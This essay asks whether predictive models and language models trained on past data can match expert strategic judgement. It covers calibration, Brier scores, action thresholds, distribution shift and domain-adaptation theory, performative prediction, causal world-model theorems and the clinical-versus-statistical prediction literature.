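# Can predictive models trained on past data match expert strategic judgement?

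## How a learned probability becomes a decision

A predictive model estimates how likely an outcome is from patterns in records of earlier cases. Banks use such models to spot stolen cards, hospitals to estimate the chance that a patient has a disease, and insurers to price home policies. People have also begun to use large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text, to estimate the chance of an election result, a war or a competitor's next product. Forecasting is only one part of how generals, ministers and chief executives choose a course of action, so whether a model can match their judgement depends on how much of the decision follows from the forecast.

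### From past cases to a probability

Fitting a predictor starts with a table in which each row is a past case, such as one card payment. Most columns hold what the bank knew at the time (amount, shop, country, hour), and the last records 1 if the payment was fraudulent and 0 if it wasn't. A simple model gives each column a weight, adds up the weighted entries and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The fitting program adjusts the weights until those numbers are as close as possible to the recorded 1s and 0s. A neural network does much the same with far more weights, and can capture more complex patterns.

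For a new payment, the model might return 0.10. This means, roughly, that about one in ten past payments that resembled it in the recorded columns turned out to be fraud. The estimate doesn't account for anything the columns don't record.

The simplest predictor gives every case the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of similar cases. If 2% of payments are fraudulent, it gives each payment a 0.02 probability of fraud. A fitted model improves on this by using the details of each case to move its estimate away from the base rate in the right direction, but its output still reflects the base rate in its training data. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a correction for when only the base rate has changed, which multiplies the model's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. For example, if a model trained on data with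 10% fraud gives a payment a 0.40 probability of fraud, the corrected probability where only 2% of payments are fraudulent is about 0.11. The correction works only if fraudulent and honest payments each still look as they did in the training data, and other kinds of change require more than this calculation.

One way to check a probability such as 0.40 is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, since a single event either happens or doesn't. Forecasts can also easily be calibrated without being useful. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

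The usual remedy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 0.5 to everything earns 0.25. The score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had learned to hedge their forecasts to suit whatever marking scheme was in force. Brier wanted a scheme that gave them no reason to. Suppose the real chance of rain is p and the forecaster announces q. The expected score is

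p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p, so the best strategy is to report p honestly. The remaining term, p(1 − p), is uncertainty that only better information can reduce.

Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. His version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles the score, so on the modern scale his forecaster scored about 0.095. Forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.21. The difference reflects the forecaster's skill at telling rainy days from dry ones, which calibration alone does not measure.

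### From a probability to an action

Suppose someone must act or hold back before knowing whether some condition is true. Let B be the gain from acting when it is true, and C the loss from acting when it is false, both measured against holding back. Acting has an expected gain of pB − (1 − p)C. That is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

This is the action threshold. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer brought it into medicine in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy patient.

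Elkan's card-payment example has enough numbers in it to show the rule at work. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may head off further fraud. Refusing an honest one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraud loses the whole amount, and approving an honest payment earns 2% of it. For two payments to which the model gives the same 10% chance of fraud, the arithmetic comes out like this:

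| Payment | B: gain from refusing a fraud | C: loss from refusing an honest payment | Refuse when p exceeds | Decision at p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $70 | $21 | 0.23 | Approve |
| $1,000 | $1,020 | $40 | 0.04 | Refuse |

The same forecast can make opposite decisions right. In the second row, the bank is right to decline a payment even though it is nine times as likely to be honest as fraudulent. The contrast can be starker in medicine. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* compares treating malaria with giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Because malaria can kill quickly, a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable, whereas doctors want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy.

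*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines prediction as using known information to generate new information, and judgement, which a probability leaves out, as working out what each action would be worth in each state of the world. In the paper's model, a safe action pays S in every state. A risky action pays either a high sum R or a low sum r, and the decision-maker has not yet worked out which it pays in which state. If v is the chance of R in any given state, the risky action's expected payoff is vR + (1 − v)r in every state. The probabilities of the states therefore don't affect the choice, and even a perfect forecast is worth nothing to someone who has done no thinking about payoffs.

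Agrawal and colleagues also state, as an assumption of their model, that only humans can do this kind of judging. The mathematics does not prove it. An LLM will produce a list of payoffs on request, but we would need evidence to know whether a patient or a board of directors would accept the list as theirs.

People often cannot put figures on B and C. For such cases, *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) reverses the rule by starting from the probability and working out how much worse one error must be than the other to justify treatment. At a probability of 20%, treatment makes sense only if failing to treat a sick patient is at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one. A doctor and patient can discuss whether it is without putting a figure on either harm.

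If nobody chooses a cut-off for turning a probability into a yes or no, the software uses its default. In many programs this is 0.5, which is right only if B and C are equal. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this default is most likely not the best one for the task.

The threshold prescribes how people should decide, but they do not reliably follow it. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the model because its thresholds look implausibly far from those they act on. The doctors may be wrong, or the analysts' B and C may omit things that doctors and patients care about, such as regret. A disagreement between a model and an expert can therefore come from the forecast or from how the stakes are weighed, and one can't tell which from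 a record of the final decisions.

### What else a strategist does

Approving a payment is a decision with two options, both known in advance. Strategic judgement means choosing a course of action under uncertainty, and it has at least four parts: framing the options, forecasting their results, valuing those results and anticipating how others will respond. Agrawal and colleagues use "judgement" to mean the third of these. In *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, Weiser and von Krogh instead divide the work into setting agendas, formulating problems, finding alternatives and selecting among them, and they think AI can help with all four. Their paper is a commentary that offers a framework but doesn't test it.

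Someone has to frame the decision by choosing which options to consider before a model can estimate any probabilities. A model can estimate the chance that a new factory will pay for itself once someone has proposed building it, but it won't produce an estimate for a licensing deal that nobody proposed.

The threshold formula assumes that p is the same whether or not you act, which is fine for rain but not for opponents. The chance that a rival cuts its prices depends on whether you cut yours first, and the rival may be trying to guess your plans at the same time. A strategist therefore needs a separate probability for each possible move, including moves that no one in the records has ever made. The economist Frank Knight, listing the ways people differ in coping with an uncertain future in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), separates forecasting other people's conduct from scientific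 judgement about natural events.

In *AI as strategist*, a 2026 article that distils a formal model, Gans argues that a strategy creates value partly by being right and partly by aligning everyone else's decisions with it. If so, a machine could pick the better course and still achieve less than a human leader whom the managers trust. Gans also assumes that machines will hold more accurate beliefs in stable, well-documented settings, such as deciding how much stock to put in each shop, and that people may do so in volatile or novel ones, such as judging whether a brand will suit a new country. This is plausible, but it is an assumption of the model that the article doesn't test.

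### Risk and uncertainty

All of this assumes that there is a sensible p to put into the formula. Knight's book famously denies that there always is. He used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists because the situation is too close to unique. In these cases, now called Knightian uncertainty, no well-founded probability is available.

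Knight gives the example of a manufacturer deciding whether to make a large commitment to expanding his factory. He can calculate the parts he can measure, but his conclusion is an estimate, and there are too few similar expansions to work out how often such estimates are wrong. A computer can output 0.62 for the expansion just as it can for a fire insurance policy, and the two numbers look equally reliable.

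Knight allowed that every gradation lies between the two extremes and that nothing is absolutely unique, so one can always form a class of cases by being loose enough about what counts as similar. But the resulting probability then depends on how loosely the class is defined. He also saw that one can instead group a single person's judgements across all sorts of situations and see how often that person is right, which matters a good deal for testing machines. Averaging a Brier score over a hundred unrelated political questions does this. The average helps show whether a forecaster's probabilities deserve trust, even though no one can say whether 0.62 was correct for any one question. Knight noted that such trust applies to a more or less defined field. A good record on elections is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about factories.

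### Fixed models and language models

*AI can become your next strategic problem*, a summary by the Finnish business school Hanken of an essay by three management scholars, makes a common objection to machine strategists, that algorithms "can only analyze what has already occurred". Human experts have no data from the future either. The objection also treats two kinds of system as one, though they have different weaknesses.

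A retailer might forecast demand with a fixed statistical model whose inputs are price, season, local income and last year's sales. If a government announces an unexpected tariff, staff can enter that day's values, but the model has no input for the tariff. The forecast will be the same as if there had been no announcement, at least until sales begin to fall or an analyst rebuilds the model.

An LLM also has fixed weights. Its developer stops feeding it training data at some date, the training cutoff, and nothing later is in the weights. But its input is text, and text can be about anything. Give it a search tool, or paste in the morning's news, and it can take account of the tariff at once. What stays in the past is its sense of what tariffs do. If this one works as earlier ones did, the LLM may forecast well. If firms now respond to tariffs in some new way, it can read the announcement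 correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. (Without search or supplied text it loses even the announcement, so it matters a great deal in any test which version people were using.)

The two also differ in what their probabilities are based on. An analyst can check the fraud model's 0.10 by counting the cases in a table. An LLM's 0.10 for a coup doesn't correspond to any list of cases that someone could count, so the main way to judge its reliability is Knight's method of scoring the forecaster over many questions.

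### Three ways to match an expert

Researchers who report that a model matches human experts usually mean that the two had equal average accuracy on the same questions. This is the easiest claim to test, because researchers can pose the questions, wait for the outcomes, and compare Brier scores. The model and the experts must answer the same questions because a forecaster who picks easy ones will score well even without skill.

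Even if a model is as accurate as an expert, its forecasts may not lead to equally valuable decisions. In the earlier example, the bank should refuse the $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 0.04. If the true chance is 0.60 and the model returns 0.90, the error worsens the expected Brier score by 0.09 but costs the bank nothing, since it refuses either way. If the true chance is 0.05 and the model returns 0.03, the expected score worsens by only 0.0004, but the bank now approves the payment and loses about $13 more on average. A forecaster with a worse score can therefore lead to more profitable decisions, depending on which errors move a forecast across the threshold.

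The most demanding standard is equal performance in rare or new situations, where an average score can almost completely hide failure. If ten of 1,000 questions concern something unprecedented, and lower scores are better, a model might score 0.10 on the 990 ordinary questions and 0.80 on the other ten, while an expert scores 0.12 and 0.30. The model would still have the better average, 0.107 to about 0.122. That average may be all a bank needs when approving card payments, but a government would choose the expert if the ten questions included whether a neighbour was about to invade.

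## Theory: what past data can guarantee when conditions change

Statisticians can prove that a predictor's past record carries over to future cases, provided that past and future cases are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Under that condition, a bank that checks a single fraud rule against 10,000 payments can be 95% confident that the error rate it observes is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. Fitting a model means picking the best of many rules, and the best rule's record may be partly luck. The margin must therefore be wider, but it grows slowly with the number of rules. For the best of a million rules, judged on the same 10,000 payments, it is about 3 points.

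The guarantee holds even if nobody understands why the rule works. It covers a rule that relies on a coincidence, as long as the coincidence continues. But Ben-David noted in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012) that most such guarantees assume the environment stays the same throughout the learning process. If the contents of the urn change, the 1.4-point figure no longer applies.

### Three kinds of shift

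A predictive model uses inputs X to predict an outcome Y. P(X) is the mix of inputs, P(Y) is the base rate of the outcome, and P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome given the inputs. A distribution shift is a change in any of these between training and use.

Covariate shift changes P(X) and leaves P(Y|X) alone. The bank signs up students, say, who make lots of small payments late at night, but a small late-night payment is as likely to be fraudulent as it always was. Label shift changes P(Y): fraud becomes rarer, while thieves and honest customers each go on making the same sorts of payment. Concept shift changes P(Y|X) itself, for example when thieves learn to imitate ordinary shopping. (A new base rate also alters P(Y|X), so label shift and concept shift overlap on these definitions. What matters in practice is whether each kind of case still looks the way it did.)

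Take a system that warns a border garrison of attacks. It raises the alarm on 90% of days with an attack and on 5% of quiet days. These are the expected counts over 10,000 days:

| Conditions | Days with an attack | True alarms | False alarms | Chance of attack, given an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% base rate, 90% detection | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% base rate, 90% detection | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
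| 1% base rate, 50% detection | 100 | 50 | 495 | 9% |

If missing an attack is nine times as bad as a wasted night, the garrison should turn out whenever the chance of attack exceeds 10%. It should therefore respond to an alarm if the chance of attack given the alarm is 67% or 15%, but not if it is 9%.

Once the garrison knows that the base rate has fallen to 1%, Elkan's correction lowers the probability of an attack after an alarm from 67% to 15%, without any new labelled cases. An analyst can also work out the new base rate from the number of alarms. If the detection and false alarm rates are still 90% and 5%, then 585 alarms in 10,000 days imply attacks on 1% of days.

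The fall in detection is much harder to spot. The system now raises 545 alarms instead of 585, and an analyst who assumes that detection is still 90% will conclude that attacks have become even rarer, at about 0.53% of days. Both explanations produce the same number of alarms, so the count cannot show which is correct. If the analyst were right, the system would miss about five attacks in 10,000 days, but it actually misses fifty. Someone has to find out which days without an alarm had an attack, which means collecting new labelled cases. At a 1% base rate, ten attacks take nearly three years to occur. Labels for fraud or computer intrusions may take longer, since victims can go months without noticing.

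The size of a shift is also a poor guide to how much it matters. *TAFFY* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, grades synthetic shifts by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Moving a 50/50 split between two outcomes to about 72/28 gives a divergence of 0.1, which the paper counts as mild. The drop in attacks from 10% to 1% gives only about 0.07, yet it makes an alarm less than a quarter as likely to be correct.

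### A bound with one unknown term

Analysts often have plenty of labelled cases from the old conditions and only unlabelled ones from the new. The best-known account of what they can promise comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users (the source) and then given to a new user (the target). For any filter in the family under consideration,

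target error ≤ source error + ½ divergence + λ

plus a small allowance for estimating the divergence from samples. Source error is how often the filter goes wrong on the old users' email, which the old labels reveal.

The divergence measures how much the new inputs differ from the old ones, counting only differences these filters can detect. Any two filters disagree on some fraction of the old messages and some fraction of the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of filters. Calculating it doesn't require knowing which new messages are spam. A similar practical check is to train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. If it can't, the two sets of inputs look alike.

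The remaining term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single filter in the family can achieve on the old users' and the new user's email. A small λ means that some filter in the family works well for everyone. If λ is large, perhaps because the new user wants newsletters that everyone else calls spam, no filter in the family works well for both, and training on the old users won't find a good one for the new user. Part of the combined error is on the new user's email, so nobody can compute λ without labels from the new user, however much old data they have.

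With a source error of 5%, half a divergence of 4 points and a λ of 3%, the filter will be wrong about at most 12% of the new user's messages. With a λ of 60%, the ceiling rises to 69%, which guarantees almost nothing, though the filter may do much better. Ben-David and colleagues expect labels to differ little between domains in practice. That seems fair for spam, because people mostly agree about what spam is. It is a much riskier assumption for a competitor or an enemy who has reasons to behave differently next time.

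More old data does not reduce the error caused by changed conditions. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound with separate terms for the error of learning from a sample, the change in P(Y|X) and the change in P(X). The first term shrinks with the square root of the number of old cases, but adding old cases does not shrink the other two. A few labelled cases from the new conditions can help more. Ben-David and colleagues also studied how to weight such a sample against a large one from the old conditions. On a task of classifying opinions as positive or negative, intermediate weightings beat using only old cases, using only new ones, and counting both equally.

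### When no method can succeed

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that a method can't, in general, get round λ by making better use of the unlabelled cases. Its construction uses points on a line, but houses on a street illustrate the same idea.

An insurer has records for the odd-numbered houses on a street, none of which has ever flooded, and now wants to cover the even-numbered ones. Suppose its rules are cut-offs, such as "houses below number 40 flood". Any stretch of the street has about as many odd houses as even ones, so the divergence, as the bound measures it, is close to zero. P(Y|X) hasn't changed either, because no house is in both groups and nothing about any house is different. Yet the even side may never flood, or it may back onto a river and flood every time. The insurer has the same data in both cases, so any prediction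 it makes for an even house is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, and in at least one case it gets half or more of the even houses wrong. λ is near 0 if the even side is dry and near 1 if it floods. A check for unfamiliar inputs wouldn't detect the problem, because the even house numbers fall among the odd ones.

The paper's other theorem covers the reverse situation, in which some rule does well on both old and new cases but the inputs differ. Here too, an unchanged P(Y|X) is not enough to guarantee success. Small divergence and small λ together are enough, and assuming that P(Y|X) is unchanged then adds nothing. This is awkward because people often use that assumption to justify applying a model to new conditions.

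It is also the usual justification for reweighting, in which the analyst gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks that the analyst cannot tell apart, because the old data and the new inputs are identical in both. Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost nothing in one task and does the reverse in the other.

These are worst cases, constructed to make the learner fail, and the paper accepts that people, animals and machines do adapt to new conditions in practice. The theorems show that the data alone cannot guarantee successful adaptation. A later paper, Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proves that unlabelled cases help in some settings. But even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger.

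One response is distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the rule with the lowest worst-case error across all distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) points out that this distance describes the size of a shift without modelling how it arises. Other methods compare data from several past environments to learn the directions in which the data tend to shift, but they protect only against further shifts in those directions. Greater robustness also makes predictions more conservative, a trade-off that *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) works out mathematically. Someone also has to choose the distance. The garrison can allow for detection falling to 70%, but nothing in its old records justifies that limit over a lower one.

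### When decisions change the data

Conditions also often change because somebody acted on the forecast. The economist Robert Lucas made a version of this argument about government policy in 1976. Economists had used past data to estimate relationships such as how unemployment moved with inflation, and they used the estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the estimates reflected choices by firms and workers whose expectations had formed under the old policies. If a government accepts steady inflation to reduce unemployment, people come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and unemployment may return to its earlier level.

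The garrison could make the same mistake. If attacks came on 1% of days while it sent out full patrols, it can't tell from its records how often they would come if it cut the patrols. Economists responded to the Lucas critique by modelling things that don't change with policy, such as what people want and what technology allows, and then working out how people would respond to each policy.

A forecast can have the same effect as the policy changes that concerned Lucas, even if no one announces a policy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Many forecasters respond to the resulting shift by retraining their models on the latest data, and the paper analyses where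 that leads.

Its worked example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same arithmetic can describe loans. Suppose a group of borrowers defaults with probability 0.6 + 0.2q, where q is the bank's forecast. Before it had a model, the bank treated them all as a 50% risk, and 70% of them defaulted. A model trained on those records forecasts 70%, and acting on that forecast raises the default rate to 74%. The bank retrains the model, which now forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the default rate both settle at 75%, and retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best model for the data that its own use produces.

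A stable forecast is calibrated, but it doesn't have the lowest Brier score. At 0.75 the expected score is 0.1875. If the bank announces 0.83 instead, about 77% of the borrowers default and the score improves to about 0.183, because the higher forecast causes more defaults and so makes the outcome easier to predict. Brier's proof that honesty is the best strategy assumed that the real chance p stays the same whatever the forecaster announces. Here p depends on the forecast, so a bank that rewards its forecasters on accuracy alone gives them a reason to announce forecasts that cause more defaults.

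Retraining settled down in this example because a one-point rise in the forecast added only a fifth of a point to the default rate. In this simple setting, according to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), repeated updating reaches a stable forecast from any starting point if changes in the forecast always produce proportionally smaller changes in the outcome. A traffic forecast may not meet this condition. If every driver believes the forecast and reacts, a predicted jam leaves the road empty and a predicted clear road fills up, so a model retrained each evening will be wrong every day. The general theorem in Perdomo and colleagues also requires a sufficiently weak response, along with conditions on the shape of the loss function (the formula that scores errors). The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not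 guaranteed to converge if any of these conditions fails.

The theorem also assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way, however often the bank uses it. Borrowers may come close to doing so, but an enemy studying the warning system won't, and neither will a rival retailer who has noticed that your prices come from an algorithm.

Successful warnings can also destroy the evidence that they were right. Suppose an alarm sounds, the garrison turns out in force, and the enemy sees this and goes home. The day is recorded as a false alarm, and retraining on it teaches the system to ignore the signs that mattered. To decide whether to turn out, the garrison needs to know the chance of attack if it does nothing. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) studies a similar predictor, which estimates what would happen with the system switched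 off. Under the paper's conditions, this predictor remains stable under retraining but doesn't minimise error on observed outcomes, so it can be the right one for the decision and still score worse on the recorded outcomes.

### Robustness and causal knowledge

Suppose the warning system detects bursts of enemy radio traffic. As before, it detects them on 90% of attack days and 5% of quiet ones, and attacks come on 10% of days. At least two explanations fit these records perfectly. A decision to attack may cause the radio traffic, as commanders pass on their orders. Or the traffic may make attacks possible, because scattered units that happen to get in touch can join forces.

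Now the garrison considers jamming the enemy's radios. If attack plans cause the radio traffic, jamming will stop the traffic, but attacks will still come on 10% of days. If the traffic makes attacks possible, jamming should reduce them to 1.2% of days, the rate recorded on naturally silent days. More records of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, because the two differ only in what they predict when someone interferes.

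Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned the causes to handle enough changes of this sort. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, and the changes are interventions on the variables in its environment, or random mixtures of interventions. The agent is told which change has taken place and must choose well without retraining. If its choices are optimal for every such change, its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that affects its goal. If they are only close to optimal, one can reconstruct an approximate model, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model has what it needs to choose well after such changes.

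The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the garrison must decide each evening, without hearing the radio, whether to turn out, and should do so if the chance of attack is above 5%. We tell it that jamming will be in force with probability r. If plans cause the traffic, the chance of attack is 10% whatever r is, so a garrison that decides well always turns out. If traffic makes attacks possible, the chance falls from 10% to 1.2% as r rises from 0 to 1, and passes 5% when r is about 0.57. A garrison that stops turning out at that point reveals both the direction of cause and effect and the 1.2% figure, whether or not it could state either.

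The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with interventions on every variable in its environment, including ones it can't observe, and whose decision doesn't affect that environment. Most real forecasters are robust to far fewer changes, and according to the paper, one could probably recover only part of a causal model from them. The theorem also doesn't imply that a model without causal knowledge will fail after any particular change. For example, a fraud model that has learned only correlations will still work if the change doesn't affect those correlations.

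Observations of X and Y alone, however many, do not in general reveal whether X causes Y or Y causes X. A model trained only on them therefore can't be robust to changes whose effects depend on the causal direction. It needs either data from interventions or extra assumptions, and a larger neural network doesn't remove the ambiguity. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes such assumptions as commitments about structure that do not follow automatically from scale.

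It's less clear what this means for an LLM. Its training text includes reports of experiments, engineering manuals and histories of what people tried and what happened, so it learns from records of other people's interventions as well as from passive observation. Richens and Everitt cite a suggestive experiment with a model trained to predict legal moves in the game Othello. The model had formed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered it, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training distribution. But Othello's rules don't change, and they note that researchers still dispute whether larger models that do well on tests of causal reasoning are reasoning about causes.

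Several extensions from 2025 and 2026 relax the theorem's conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to agents whose actions affect their environment, as they do in most strategic decisions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that someone tells the agent what has changed. It shows that if the same situation can arise in two environments but require different actions, an agent that does well in both must remember something that distinguishes them. For example, a garrison that hears the same alarm in a year of 90% detection and in a year of 50% detection can respond correctly only if it has kept track of which year it is in.

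A related group of results swaps changes in the environment for variety in the goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve many different goals, each requiring a series of steps, in an environment whose rules stay fixed. They prove that one can read off from its choices an estimate of the probability P that an action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

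√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the greatest number of steps in a goal and δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. Long-range competence therefore requires an accurate model of the environment. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model, even if it acts perfectly.

The formula is less useful for rare events. If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07 for a result that happens half the time. For a result with a probability of 1%, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible or as more than twice as likely as it is. An agent can therefore perform very well on ordinary goals and still be badly wrong about how likely the rare events are that a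 strategist may care about most.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of tasks, whereas the earlier proofs required it to do well on every one. Nayebi also points out that even a perfect model of what each action leads to doesn't in general settle what would have happened in a particular past case if someone had acted differently. One such question is whether a merger would have worked under another chief executive. Strategists ask questions like this whenever they try to learn from a single historical episode, and they need assumptions to answer them, just as a machine does.

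A good causal model may not help much if the agent uses it poorly. *CausalNav* (2026) tests learned models for controlling physical systems whose parameters change. Researchers usually judge such models by how well they recover the causal structure and how accurately they predict several steps ahead. In this setting, neither measure predicted whether the model improved the choice of action. This result doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern agents that already choose well, but it suggests that measuring causal accuracy is no substitute for testing decisions.

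### Where a human advantage could come from

The impossibility results apply to people as well as models. They cover every procedure that turns old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones into predictions, so a person who has only those cases to go on is no better placed than an algorithm. The theorems therefore don't show on their own that human strategists will beat models whenever conditions change. David Hume made the general point about human reasoning in the eighteenth century, when he argued that experience can't prove that the future will resemble the past, because any argument from experience already assumes that it will.

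Richens and Everitt's main example of an agent that must be robust is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. The doctor must judge their risks without first experimenting on them. To do this well, the doctor has to know roughly how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge, and the theorem doesn't show which of them has it.

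In some respects, people are at a greater disadvantage than models. An executive's 20 major decisions provide far less evidence than a bank's 10,000 payments. The calculation that gave the bank a margin of 1.4 points gives a margin of about 30 points for the executive's success rate, even if conditions have not changed. Luck can also make people look like skilled strategists. If 1,000 people toss coins to answer ten unprecedented yes-or-no questions, about one of them will get all ten right.

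In the insurer's case, the advantage comes from knowing that a river runs behind the even-numbered houses, which anyone who has walked down the street can see, and that rivers flood. The river's location is new information. Knowing that rivers flood is causal knowledge, and it makes one look at the river more useful than any number of records from the odd-numbered side. Some management scholars argue that good strategists do something similar when they build theories about why a business will work.

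Experiments are a third source, and often the strongest. The garrison could read its radio logs for a century without learning whether the traffic makes attacks possible. If it jams the enemy's radios for 30 days and no attack comes, it has good evidence that attacks depend on the traffic, because the chance of no attack is about 71% if they do and only 4% if they don't. A company can test prices in a similar way in a few towns. But a government can't try out a war, and an experiment on an opponent also shows the opponent what the government is thinking about.

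Software can use these sources too. An LLM with a search tool can find the river on a map, and it was trained on a great deal of writing about floods. Online retailers let software run price experiments. A fixed model whose only input is a house number has none of these sources, so the person who walked down the street should outperform it. Before crediting human judgement with the difference, one would want to give the machine the same map, reports and test results and see how much of the gap remained.

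## Recorded cases: statistical formulas compared with experts

Researchers have been giving experts and formulas the same kind of case file since the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois Parole Board, wanted to predict which prisoners would reoffend after release. He scored each man on 21 facts, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, giving one point for each favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

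*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports Burgess's comparison of his method with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's count, with a cut-off of ten points, was right 86% of the time when it predicted that a man would keep to his parole and 51% when it predicted a violation. It did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, and it made a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

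### From Meehl to Grove

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons of formulas with experts in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a specialist makes the judgement in their head. Statistical prediction applies a fixed rule drawn from past rates, so the same file always produces the same answer. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the book covered about 20 studies, with outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate than the clinicians in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

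*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, is the best-known later count. This meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, covers 136 comparisons in health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in 6%. Grove says "clearly" meant a gap of nine or ten percentage points in the success rate, though Recht puts it at about five. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Experienced judges did no better against them than novices did, and clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview.

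Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the formula as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert. The two were equal in nearly half of the comparisons. In those cases, the main argument for the formula is that adding up points takes almost no time, whereas a case conference takes several people an afternoon.

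These studies tested only one of the four parts of strategic judgement, forecasting, and only on questions whose possible outcomes were already listed. Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. The formula and the expert had to have the same data, in a form the formula could use, and he scored them on their average success. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

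### Why simple formulas win

The formulas in these studies were mostly regressions, which are weighted sums fitted to past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared experts with several cruder formulas and showed that regression was often unnecessary. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

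| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (29 clinical psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades (80 Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (41 Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (an admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

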